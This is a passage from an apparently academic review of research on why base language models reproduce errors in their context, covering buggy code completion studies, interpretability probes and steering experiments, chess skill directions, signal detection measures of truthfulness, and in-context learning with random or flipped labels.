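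The table also shows that bugs lowered the scores of the larger CodeGen and InCoder models by more points than those of the smaller ones, but by a smaller proportion. For CodeGen, the gap between correct and buggy openings was 42 points for the smaller model and 52 for the larger one, so it grew with size, as it had for Codex. But the larger model kept 5.6% of its original score, while the smaller one kept only 1.6%.

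### Errors of the same kind

If a model imitates errors, the errors it makes should match the ones in its prompt. Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) looked for this in ordinary Python code in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*. They took 100,000 files from GitHub, cut each one off just after a function's docstring, and had CodeGen write the function ten times. The files came from projects that began after CodeGen's training data was collected. They checked each file before and after the completion with Pyflakes, which detects certain errors without running the code, so any new error came from the model.

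The results below are for the 2-billion-parameter version of CodeGen. An undefined name is one that the code uses but never defines. An f-string is text with slots for values, and the f-string error is marking text as an f-string without giving it any slots.

| Error | Rate when the file already had this error | Rate when it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 26.3% | 3.4% | 8 |
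| Unused variable | 14.1% | 1.7% | 8 |
| F-string without slots | 20.6% | 0.1% | 216 |
| Name redefined before use | 2.4% | 0.1% | 21 |
| Local variable used before it has a value | 7.0% | 0.06% | 109 |

An earlier error therefore made an error of the same type between 8 and 216 times as likely. Ding and colleagues suggest that this may be an unwanted effect of in-context learning. The f-string result is easy to explain this way, because such f-strings are harmless and a programmer who makes every string an f-string out of habit will produce them throughout a file. A good predictor should therefore predict more of them.

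However, the comparison is between different files, and files with an error differ from files without one in many other ways. Some code relies on names that another program supplies when it runs. Pyflakes would report those names as undefined, both in the original code and in a completion that sensibly reused them. Ding and colleagues also compared only errors of the same type, so their figures can't show whether CodeGen was inferring that an author is careless or only copying a local habit. If it were inferring carelessness, an undefined name should also make unused variables more likely, not just other undefined names.

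Most of the errors had no earlier example in the context. Only 26% of the undefined names, 35% of the faulty f-strings and 9% of the unused variables appeared in files that already had the same kind of error. Larger models did not reliably avoid errors. They used fewer undefined variables but more undefined functions, so the overall rate of undefined names was nearly the same for the smallest model (4.5%) and the largest (4.3%).

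He, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers on the quality of generated code. They list the training data, the model's design, the prompt and the sampling method among the causes of defects, and conclude that the field still needs controlled studies that trace a defect to its cause. Ding and colleagues, for example, used files that already contained an unused variable. They would have learned much more about the effect of context by planting one in a random half of the files.

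### Bugs that programmers really wrote

A model that predicts human code should sometimes write the bugs a human would, even when the prompt contains none. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), using 16,899 single-statement bugs that developers had later fixed in popular Java projects. In a typical one, the code checks whether a width is at least 1 when it should check whether it is more than 1.

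The researchers gave each model the code that came before the faulty statement. This code was identical in the buggy and the corrected version of the file, so it didn't favour either. They then counted how often the model's continuation matched the historical bug and how often it matched the fix:

| Model | Bugs | Fixes | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million parameters | 3,429 | 1,635 | 2.10 |
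| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 3,924 | 2,096 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 1.30 |
| Codex, smaller version | 3,775 | 1,833 | 2.06 |
| Codex, larger version | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |

In places where a human programmer had made a simple mistake, Codex reproduced the bug about twice as often as the fix. Such bugs occur about once in every 1,600 lines of code, and the test left out the many similar places where programmers had written the correct line the first time. The result therefore doesn't mean that Codex writes two buggy lines for every correct one.

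This selection is almost an advantage for the continuation reading, because people first wrote a bug in each of these places. A model that predicts what people write should reproduce many of these bugs, and a better predictor should reproduce more. The largest CodeGen model did match 16% more bugs than the smallest, but it also matched 72% more fixes, so the ratio of fixes to bugs rose with model size. Someone who favours the attempt reading could cite that trend, although a better predictor would also match more fixes, because people wrote the corrected code too.

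Jesse and colleagues also tried several ways of improving the prompt. When they told the larger Codex model to fix bugs in the code below, its fixes more than doubled to 4,814, but its bugs also rose, to 6,228. When another prompt included both the faulty and the corrected code, labelled as buggy and fixed, Codex still wrote the bug more often than the fix (6,565 times to 6,055). Because the prompt contained the answer, these errors can't all come from an inability to work out the right code. Codex may have copied whichever version fitted best, with the labels having little effect.

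An ordinary comment describing the next statement worked better. With comments generated from the corrected code, the larger Codex model wrote 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes. These comments revealed part of the answer because they described what the correct code does, so the researchers also tried comments generated from the buggy code. Codex then wrote about 1.6 bugs for every fix, compared with 1.96 when there was no comment. The researchers conclude that having relevant comments at all pushes the model towards better code.

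A simple explanation for this is that the comment indicates what the next statement is about. The fix usually differs from the bug by only a few characters, so a model with a better idea of the statement will match both versions more often, and both counts did rise sharply. The result would also fit the more complicated idea that comments are a sign of a careful author, but the smaller models don't fit that idea well, since misleading comments made the ratio worse for all three sizes of PolyCoder.

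### Had the models seen the bug before?

A model might reproduce a historical bug because it has memorised the buggy line. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* that memorisation is a large part of the problem. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects, and gave seven models the code up to the faulty line. On average the models produced 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug. For GPT-4o, a post-trained model, 83% of the buggy lines were identical.

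The near-even split comes partly from the scoring. Guo and colleagues classed each line as correct or buggy by whether it was closer to the fixed or the buggy version. The two versions are usually very similar, so a line that is wrong in some unrelated way can be classed either way almost by chance. Among exact matches, the four openly available models in the main test reproduced the fix 152 times and the bug 113 times, the opposite of what Jesse and colleagues found.

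GPT-4o's exact matches suggest memorisation. In the main test, 28% of its completions were identical to the historical bug. The share fell to 6% on a set of faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which its training data was less likely to contain. But the newer faults come from a different collection, so their age may not be the only reason for the drop. Guo and colleagues could not check what the models' training data contained.

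Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, could check this because they chose models whose code training data is largely public: three sizes of StarCoder2, the base version of SmolLM3, and Mellum, which also had some private training data. They took the 16,899 bugs from Jesse and colleagues' study and searched for the buggy and fixed versions of each statement in The Stack v2, the code collection used to train these models. They found neither version in 67% of cases, both in 13%, only the fix in 14% and only the bug in 7%.

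They then sampled five continuations for each case at temperature 0.8. In every group, the models wrote the bug much more often than the fix. This was true even when neither version was in the training data, so memorising the particular line can't be the whole explanation. Exposure still mattered, since the models reproduced bugs most often when the training data contained only the bug. But having only the fix in the data raised the number of fixes just slightly for StarCoder2 and hardly at all for SmolLM3.

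Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these bugs are natural things to write, since people wrote them and they got past testing and perhaps code review. A model that has learned how people usually write code will assign them a high probability even if it hasn't seen the particular line. It would then be imitating a typical error rather than reproducing a specific one. Another possibility is that the models had to guess because the preceding code didn't contain enough information to determine the correct line. Al-Kaswan and colleagues mention this problem too, since they gave the models only the earlier part of one file and not the rest of the project.

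The kinds of bug most affected by exposure support the point about missing information. When the bug and the fix differed by a number, the models often preferred whichever version they had seen, according to the preference measures. The right number for a timeout or a buffer often depends on the project and can't be deduced from the preceding code. When the difference was an operator, which is easier to infer from the surrounding logic, the models preferred the fix regardless of which version they had seen.

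In this study, StarCoder2 favoured bugs to a similar degree at 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, whereas CodeGen's balance between correct and buggy code had improved with size. Neither result matches the Codex experiment, where the gap grew with size, but the prompts for StarCoder2 and CodeGen contained no planted bugs, so they tested something different.

### Why the fix can look more probable than the bug

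Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to each version, and some comparisons favoured the fix. One measure was the lowest probability of any token in the statement. Another was perplexity, which is based on the average probability per token and is lower for text the model predicts better. The figures below are for StarCoder2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Found in the training data | Fix preferred, by lowest token probability | Fix preferred, by perplexity |
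|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 76% | 57% |
| Both versions | 73% | 51% |
| Only the fix | 68% | 62% |
| Only the bug | 78% | 44% |

The researchers conclude that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable, and that sampling can still produce the bug. The mismatch could also come from the measures in the table. How often a statement appears in samples at temperature one depends on the product of all its token probabilities, and neither measure is that product.

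Suppose the bug and the fix differ in two tokens, which have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 in the bug and 0.3 and 0.3 in the fix. The lowest probability is 0.2 for the bug and 0.3 for the fix, so the fix scores higher on this measure. But multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.12 for the bug and 0.09 for the fix, so the model will write the bug four times for every three times it writes the fix.

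Perplexity can also mislead because it averages over tokens and so doesn't account for length. Suppose the bug has two tokens with a probability of 0.4 each, and the fix has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The fix has lower perplexity, but its total probability is only about 0.06, compared with 0.16 for the bug, so the model generates the bug more than twice as often. Fixes tend to be longer than bugs in this collection, since correcting a line often means adding a condition that the programmer forgot. Samples will therefore tend to contain the bug even when each token of the fix is slightly more predictable.

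The lowest-probability measure favoured the fix most strongly when the training data contained only the bug, and least strongly when it contained only the fix. If the measure reflected what the model had learned about correct code, one would expect the reverse, or no difference. Ties may partly explain this. The bug and the fix often begin with the same tokens, which have the same probabilities in both, so the two versions get equal scores if the least likely token is one of these. The percentages for bug and fix add up to 100, so ties must have been counted for one side, and counting them for the fix would inflate its share. Perplexity seldom produces ties, and it gave a much more even result.

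### What exact matching and old bugs leave out

Jesse and colleagues and Al-Kaswan and colleagues counted only continuations that exactly matched the historical bug or fix, though the earlier study ignored differences in spacing. About 60% of the larger Codex model's continuations matched neither. Jesse and colleagues checked 401 of these by hand and found that 4.7% were equivalent to the fix and 3.5% to the bug. If the sample is representative, counting those as matches would lower Codex's ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to about 1.75. The same correction would lower the largest CodeGen model's ratio from 1.30 to about 1.15. Exact matching therefore somewhat exaggerates the preference for bugs, but the preference remains after the correction. Exact matching also favours shorter statements, because a model has fewer chances to depart from them.

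The choice of bugs probably matters more. A collection like this never includes mistakes that programmers fix before saving the code to the project's shared history, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues think it may often miss bugs that developers fix within a few commits (saved sets of changes) too. A bug that survives for years also has more time to spread into copies of the project, and so into training data. When the training data contained only the buggy version, developers had taken an average of 14,152 commits to fix the bug, compared with 4,735 when the data contained neither the buggy nor the fixed version.

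The bugs that models reproduce are also the ones that people are slow to notice. Developers had originally needed a median of 265 commits to correct the bugs that Codex reproduced, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix instead.

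## When a model continues an error, does it internally represent the right answer?

A model that continues an error sometimes represents the right answer internally, at least in part. Researchers have found information about the right answer inside models that were giving a wrong one, and in a few experiments they improved the output by changing the model's internal state but not the prompt. This is consistent with the continuation reading, because a model can have information about the right answer without aiming to give it, as in the example of the careless programmers.

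### How researchers read a model's internal state

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. At every token it has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer updates the state by adding to those numbers. Some parts of each layer, called attention heads, bring in information from earlier tokens, while the other parts work on one token at a time. After the last layer, a final step turns the state into probabilities for the next token.

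The simplest way to look inside a model is the logit lens, which takes the state after, say, layer 10 and converts it into next-token probabilities as if the model had no more layers. Researchers can then follow how these intermediate predictions change from layer to layer.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's internal state, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the state contains that information in some form. But the model may not use it, and the probe may have computed part of the answer itself.

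To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the state and see how the output changes. They might switch off an attention head, copy in the state from a different prompt, or shift the state in a chosen direction. For example, they could find a direction for truth by averaging the states for many true statements and subtracting the average for false ones. If the model relies on that direction, adding it to a new state should make the answer "true" more likely.

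### False examples and late layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave base models few-shot prompts for 14 classification datasets, on subjects such as sentiment and news topics. The examples had correct labels in one version of the prompts and consistently swapped labels in the other. In a toy dataset, for example, every vegetable might be labeled "sport" in the swapped version.

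After 40 false examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, was 28 points lower than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it became about twice as likely to choose the label that the false pattern called for, so its errors weren't random. The Codex experiment didn't check for this.

The logit lens showed where the two versions parted. In the early layers, GPT-J's draft answers were about equally accurate after correct and false examples. On all but two datasets, the split came between layers 13 and 14 of its 28. Accuracy then rose towards the final layer if the examples were correct and fell if they were false. Removing the late layers therefore helped after false examples and cost little after correct ones:

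| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's improvement is clearly larger than noise, though stopping early helped in all 11 models Halawi and colleagues tested. Even the shortened GPT-J was 16 points less accurate after false examples than after correct ones, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the model had the right answer all along and lost it at the end.

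Most of the damage came from attention heads. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that, on reaching "beet", attend to the labels of earlier vegetables and make those labels more likely. They switched off the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly on the toy dataset, about 1% of the total. Across the 14 real datasets, the gap between correct and false examples shrank by an average of 38.9%, with only a small loss after correct examples. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The rest of the gap remained either because other parts of the model also copy false labels or because switching heads off itself does some damage.

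One could object that GPT-J made no mistake, because if a prompt consistently calls vegetables "sport", then "sport" is arguably the correct label for the next one. The researchers tested a version of this objection by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task. If the model were only learning a new code, its draft answers should have looked the same with either pair of labels. But after false examples, the draft answers in the middle layers were better than chance only with the real words. The middle layers evidently favour the words' ordinary meanings, though this doesn't settle which answer was correct for the prompt.

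Newer models also seem to resolve such conflicts in their late layers. According to *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models encode both the correct and corrupted rules in their middle layers and settle on one in the late layers. *When Context Misleads* (2026) traces part of the effect of misleading examples in Qwen3-4B Base to late-layer neurons.

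*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports the most dramatic result of this kind, though also the easiest to doubt. Liu gave six base models eight examples, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, the draft answer was "dog" nearly 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 and never by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

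But Liu's accuracy figure covers only descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured the word "dog" for any reason would also score 100%. The score also fell with balanced labels, from nearly 100% to 49%, even though those prompts gave the model no reason to override anything. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention on another model, Pythia-1B. When Liu copied in the attention heads' output at three layers from a prompt with balanced labels, the probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the same as with the balanced prompt itself. This shows where the labels have their effect, but not that the right answer was already present.

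### Playing at the level of the game so far

Chess allows a more direct test of whether a model matches the quality of its document, because players have numerical ratings (Elo) and a chess program can measure how well the model plays. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers to predict the next character in records of 16 million online games, without giving them the rules or telling them to win. They are base models in the sense used here, although their only training text was chess games.

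The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. A second probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Since the ratings weren't in the training text, the model must have learned to estimate skill from the moves.

To find a skill direction, Karvonen averaged the model's internal state between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by strong players, then subtracted the same average over 2,000 games by weak players. Karvonen then added or subtracted this direction while the models played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated about 1300. Some games started from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. In the win rates below, a draw counts as half a win.

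| Model and start | No change | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The random starts matter most. Random moves resemble the play of a very weak player, and the skill probe classed 99.4% of games that began this way as low-skill. If the model was continuing the game at the level it had estimated, it should have played badly and recovered some strength when the estimate was raised. Both happened, and raising the estimate increased the larger model's win rate by a factor of 2.6 with no new training and no change to the moves in its prompt.

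Lowering the skill direction is less informative, because many kinds of interference would make a model play worse. Raising it hardly helped in games from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests this is because the players in the training games had an average rating of 1690, already above the models' ability, although chess models can outplay the people they learned from. If so, the models made most of their errors in ordinary games because they couldn't play better, while many of their errors after a random start were imitated.

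An alternative explanation is that random openings confuse the model. The skill direction might then have helped by making the game look more normal, since strong players' games contain fewer strange moves. Karvonen's results don't rule this out, but the direction came from ordinary games between people, so it is more natural to read it as a direction for skill.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess transformer that takes the players' ratings as input and predicts which moves people with those ratings would play. It works from board positions, so it isn't a language model, but it allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers could change the rating while keeping the board the same. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at low ratings and plays the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts,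 such as whether a particular piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate at every rating.

Detecting a threat is easier than finding the best reply, so the researchers also retrained only Maia-2's output layer, using the model's own high-rating moves. On new positions at the lowest ratings, it then chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. The retrained layer may have learned some chess of its own, but strengthening relevant internal directions without retraining also raised the rate to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random directions. Maia-2 therefore represents more about the position than its weak play shows.

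### A feature for errors in code

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found an internal signal for code errors in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network to express the model's internal state as a sum of directions called features. The network had about a million features and used fewer than 300 for a typical token.

One feature became active when a Python function misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. Raising the feature far above its normal range on correct code made the model invent an error message. Lowering it on the faulty function made the model give the result the function would have returned without the mistake. With a slightly different prompt, lowering it made the model rewrite the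 function with the correct spelling. The researchers describe this last result as delicate because it depended on details of the prompt.

So the model detected the error, and the detection affected what it wrote. However, the prompts were records of a Python session, where an error message is both the likely and the correct text after a bug. The experiment didn't test whether the same feature would make a model write new bugs after old ones. One could test this by lowering the feature's activation on prompts like those OpenAI gave Codex and counting the problems solved. Claude 3 Sonnet was also post-trained, so we can only infer that the result applies to base models.

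Attempts to improve code by steering a model's activations have had little success. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that pushing a model towards a direction associated with correct code fixed only 4.04% of its faulty programs. Pushing it towards the direction for incorrect code made it repeat the digit 8. A model's token probabilities sometimes favour the fix over the bug, but even then the model may not internally represent a correct program.

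### Sensitivity and response bias

A model can also give wrong answers because it favours one response. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure this bias separately from the ability to tell true statements from false ones. Suppose one model answers "True" to 90% of true statements and 60% of false ones, and another answers "True" to 40% of true statements and 10% of false ones. If half the statements are true, both models are right 65% of the time. The first favours "True" and the second favours "False", but they distinguish true statements from false ones equally well.

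Let H be the share of true statements that get the answer "True", and F the share of false statements that do. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The two measures are

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Both models have a sensitivity of 1.03. The criterion, which measures response bias, is −0.77 for the first and +0.77 for the second.

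Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied these measures to six recent base models and their post-trained versions. Sensitivity here is based on the probabilities of the two answers, so it can show a difference between true and false statements even when a model gives the same answer every time. Zero is chance level, and a negative value means the model tends to give "True" a higher probability for false statements than for true ones. A bias toward one answer can't cause a negative value, because it shifts every statement in the same direction.

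One test used 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest possible sensitivity was 4.54, and probes reached it in all six base models. The models' own answers were very different:

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
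| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, a strong response bias with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0. They also had a sensitivity problem that the bias can't explain. The Gemma figures are less reliable because those base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the two permitted answers.

Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the statements and that some of them used it incorrectly when answering. The probe results don't quite establish this, because every statement in the set was negated. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the result, so the base model might have represented the fact without combining it with the word "not". Consistent with this, when Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements and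 applied it to the negated ones, it ranked false statements above true ones in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but ranked them correctly in the fine-tuned versions.

Fine-tuning also changed how OLMo 2 encoded the statements. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's internal state for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12, the base model's sensitivity rose from 0.34 to 2.59 on a sample of 100 pairs. In Apertus, the same kind of copying had much less effect, and most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement. The base version of Apertus is therefore more likely than that of OLMo 2 to have represented the right answer without using it correctly.

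On affirmative statements about varied facts, the gap between a model's answers and a probe is much smaller. The base version of OLMo 2 already used most of the information a probe could find. Its answers had a sensitivity of 1.79, compared with 2.15 for the probe, and post-training raised the sensitivity of its answers only to 1.84.

Post-training can also make answers worse. Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and their sensitivity was on average 0.34 lower after post-training. Probes did well at this task, but so did classifiers that only counted words, so a successful probe may tell us little about what a model has computed.

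The base models also gave too little weight to the stated mixture of texts. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should shift an ideal observer's log-odds by 2.77. The base models shifted by between 0.18 and 1.40. Base models in the coin-flip experiment had similarly largely ignored a stated bias. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by more than 2.77.

Laubrock's prompts contained no planted errors, so the study doesn't test whether models continue errors. It does show that a base model can answer wrongly when nothing in the prompt suggests an unreliable author. The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 had no trouble with negation, presumably because their pretraining data included instruction-like text, as Laubrock suggests.

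### Does a hidden right answer show an aim?

Imitating these errors takes some knowledge, as with the homework sums with the forgotten carry. GPT-J has to recognise that beets are vegetables before it can give them the same false label, and a chess model can better predict which threat a weak player will miss if it detects the threat. The continuation reading therefore predicts that models will often contain correct information while they produce errors. A model that was always trying to give the correct answer, or to win the game, should have used that information.

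But a model's output can also differ from its internal information for reasons other than imitation. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models that encoded the right count of repeated tokens before a single late block replaced it with a fixed wrong number. Nothing in the task encouraged a wrong answer, so this looks like an ordinary defect.

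Using the information wouldn't show that the model has an aim either. When Karvonen amplified the skill direction, the chess model won more games. It could have been trying harder to win or predicting a stronger player, and the win rates fit both explanations. The second is simpler, because training rewarded only next-character prediction. To support the first, an experiment would have to show the model playing to win in a way that the records of strong players wouldn't lead it to predict.

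## Do examples in a prompt teach a base model the task or tell it which task is meant?

Examples mostly tell a base model which task is meant, though large base models can also learn a new rule from them. The difference affects how we should interpret a wrong answer. If every bad review in a prompt is labeled "positive", a model that gives the next bad review the same label has mislabeled the review but followed the examples.

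Solved examples became a standard way to use language models with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100. A short few-shot prompt might look like this:

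```
Review: The plot never gets going.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I laughed the whole way through.
Sentiment: positive

Review: A dull script and wooden acting.
Sentiment:
```

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. A few dozen trivia questions can't teach a model the answers to different ones, so the examples presumably showed GPT-3 what sort of answer to give. On most tasks, larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from examples than smaller versions did. Brown and colleagues took no position on whether the model learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises patterns from its training.

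### Three things an example might do

The labeled reviews above could help by identifying the task. The words "positive" and "negative" under film reviews suggest sentiment classification, which probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

The examples could also teach the model a mapping from reviews to labels. It would need them for this if the labels were "foo" and "bar", because it learned nothing in training about which of those goes with a bad review.

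Examples could also indicate how good the answers in the document are, as the buggy functions in the Codex experiment may have done. A docstring already specified what each new function should do, so the bugs can't have lowered Codex's score by making the task unclear.

Researchers try to separate these effects by changing the labels:

| Labels in the examples | Task they identify | Mapping they teach | Author they suggest |
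|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sentiment | The usual one | Reliable |
| Random | Sentiment | None | Careless |
| Flipped | Sentiment | The reverse of the usual one | Consistent, but wrong or using a code |
| "Foo" and "bar" | Unclear | A new one | Consistent, using a code |

### Finding a task the model already knows

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argue that GPT-3 often learns nothing from examples, which mainly help it locate a task it already knows. They tested this on French-to-English translation. Ten translated sentences can't teach a model French, so it must already know the language, and a good prompt without examples should work as well.

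They tried two such prompts on Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3. One put the French phrase after "French:" and ended with "English:". The other described a masterful French translator who "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". The BLEU scores below measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
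| Brown and colleagues' format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

For Curie, a prompt with only the language names scored higher than one with ten examples in the original format, and adding ten examples to the names made almost no difference. A single example lowered both models' scores. Reynolds and McDonell found from the outputs that the models had treated the example as part of a continuing story, so its meaning carried over into the next translation.

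The "masterful translator" prompt contains no examples but suggests that the translation will be good. Compared with the prompt that uses language names, it improved Babbage's score by three points and slightly lowered Curie's, so it is weak evidence that such signals of quality matter.

The argument is convincing for translation, but one language pair can't show what examples do in general. Even for translation, Brown and colleagues reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for the model that Reynolds and McDonell take to be Curie. That is higher than any score in the table, and Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat the test with that many examples.

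If examples mainly tell a model which known task is meant, training it to follow instructions might do the same. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on instructions and tested them without examples. The trained models' scores across tasks correlated with those of the base models given examples. This fits the idea that both methods use the same abilities from pretraining, but some correlation would appear anyway if certain tasks are harder for every model.

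### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the labels in the examples need to be correct. They used six models, five of them base models, the smallest with 774 million parameters and the largest GPT-3. They scored each model in two ways on up to 26 datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt.

Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. When the models had to predict the label directly, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than shuffling the real labels did. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups tested. When the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, models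 did about as poorly as they did with no examples.

So the examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt in the strict sense of picking up the mapping between inputs and labels, but did in a broader sense that includes adapting to the format.

Some effects were larger than the average. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial text. Several models did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose.

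The scoring may hide a further effect, because an answer counted as correct if the right label was the most probable one, even by a small margin. Suppose that 90% of the people who write lists of labelled reviews get nine labels in ten right, while the other 10% guess. After 16 examples with 8 wrong labels, an ideal predictor would assign a 99.7% probability to the author guessing. It would give the correct label for the next review a probability of 0.501, which would still count as correct.

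A real model that was this unsure would probably make more mistakes than Min and colleagues found, since small errors in its probabilities would often change the top label. The wrong labels therefore seem to have affected their models less than they would have affected an ideal predictor. The same may be true of errors in worked solutions. Min and colleagues cite a later study by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, in which wrong equations in the examples hurt performance less than expected, but explanations borrowed from other problems hurt it a lot.

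### Flipped labels

Flipping the labels in a prompt's examples teaches the opposite of the usual mapping from inputs to labels, whereas randomizing them removes the mapping altogether. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in the examples but scored the models against the usual answers. They used six tasks with two possible labels, such as sentiment and hate speech detection, and gave 16 examples of each class. A model that normally gets 80% right would still get 80% if it ignored the flipped labels, and 20% if it followed them by reversing all its answers.

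When every label in the prompt's examples was flipped, the accuracy of Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31%, so 69% of its answers followed the reversed labels. Small models mostly kept to the usual labels, and the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to chance. Among post-trained models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, but no version of Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with instruction training, did worse than chance.

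This is compatible with Min and colleagues' finding that labels hardly matter. As Wei and colleagues point out, random labels in a two-label task amount to flipping half of them, which favours neither the usual rule nor the reversed one. Suppose the labeller follows one of these rules but gets one label in ten wrong. If 8 of 16 labels fit the usual rule and 8 fit the reversed one, the examples are equally probable under both rules, and a model has no reason to give up the usual one. If all 16 fit the reversed rule, they are 9¹⁶ times as probable under that rule, or nearly two million billion times, which is enough to outweigh a very strong expectation that "positive" means positive.

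The two studies also used different models. Most of the models Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Wei and colleagues found that models in that range rarely follow flipped labels. The only much larger one, GPT-3, didn't follow them either. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J lost almost 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples.

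### Learning a new mapping

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish task recognition, in which a model identifies a task and applies what it already knows, from task learning, in which it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. To measure recognition, they gave the examples in the prompt random labels. To measure learning, they removed any task description and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They had found that models associate "0" with "negative", so they also changed which number stood for which class from prompt to prompt.

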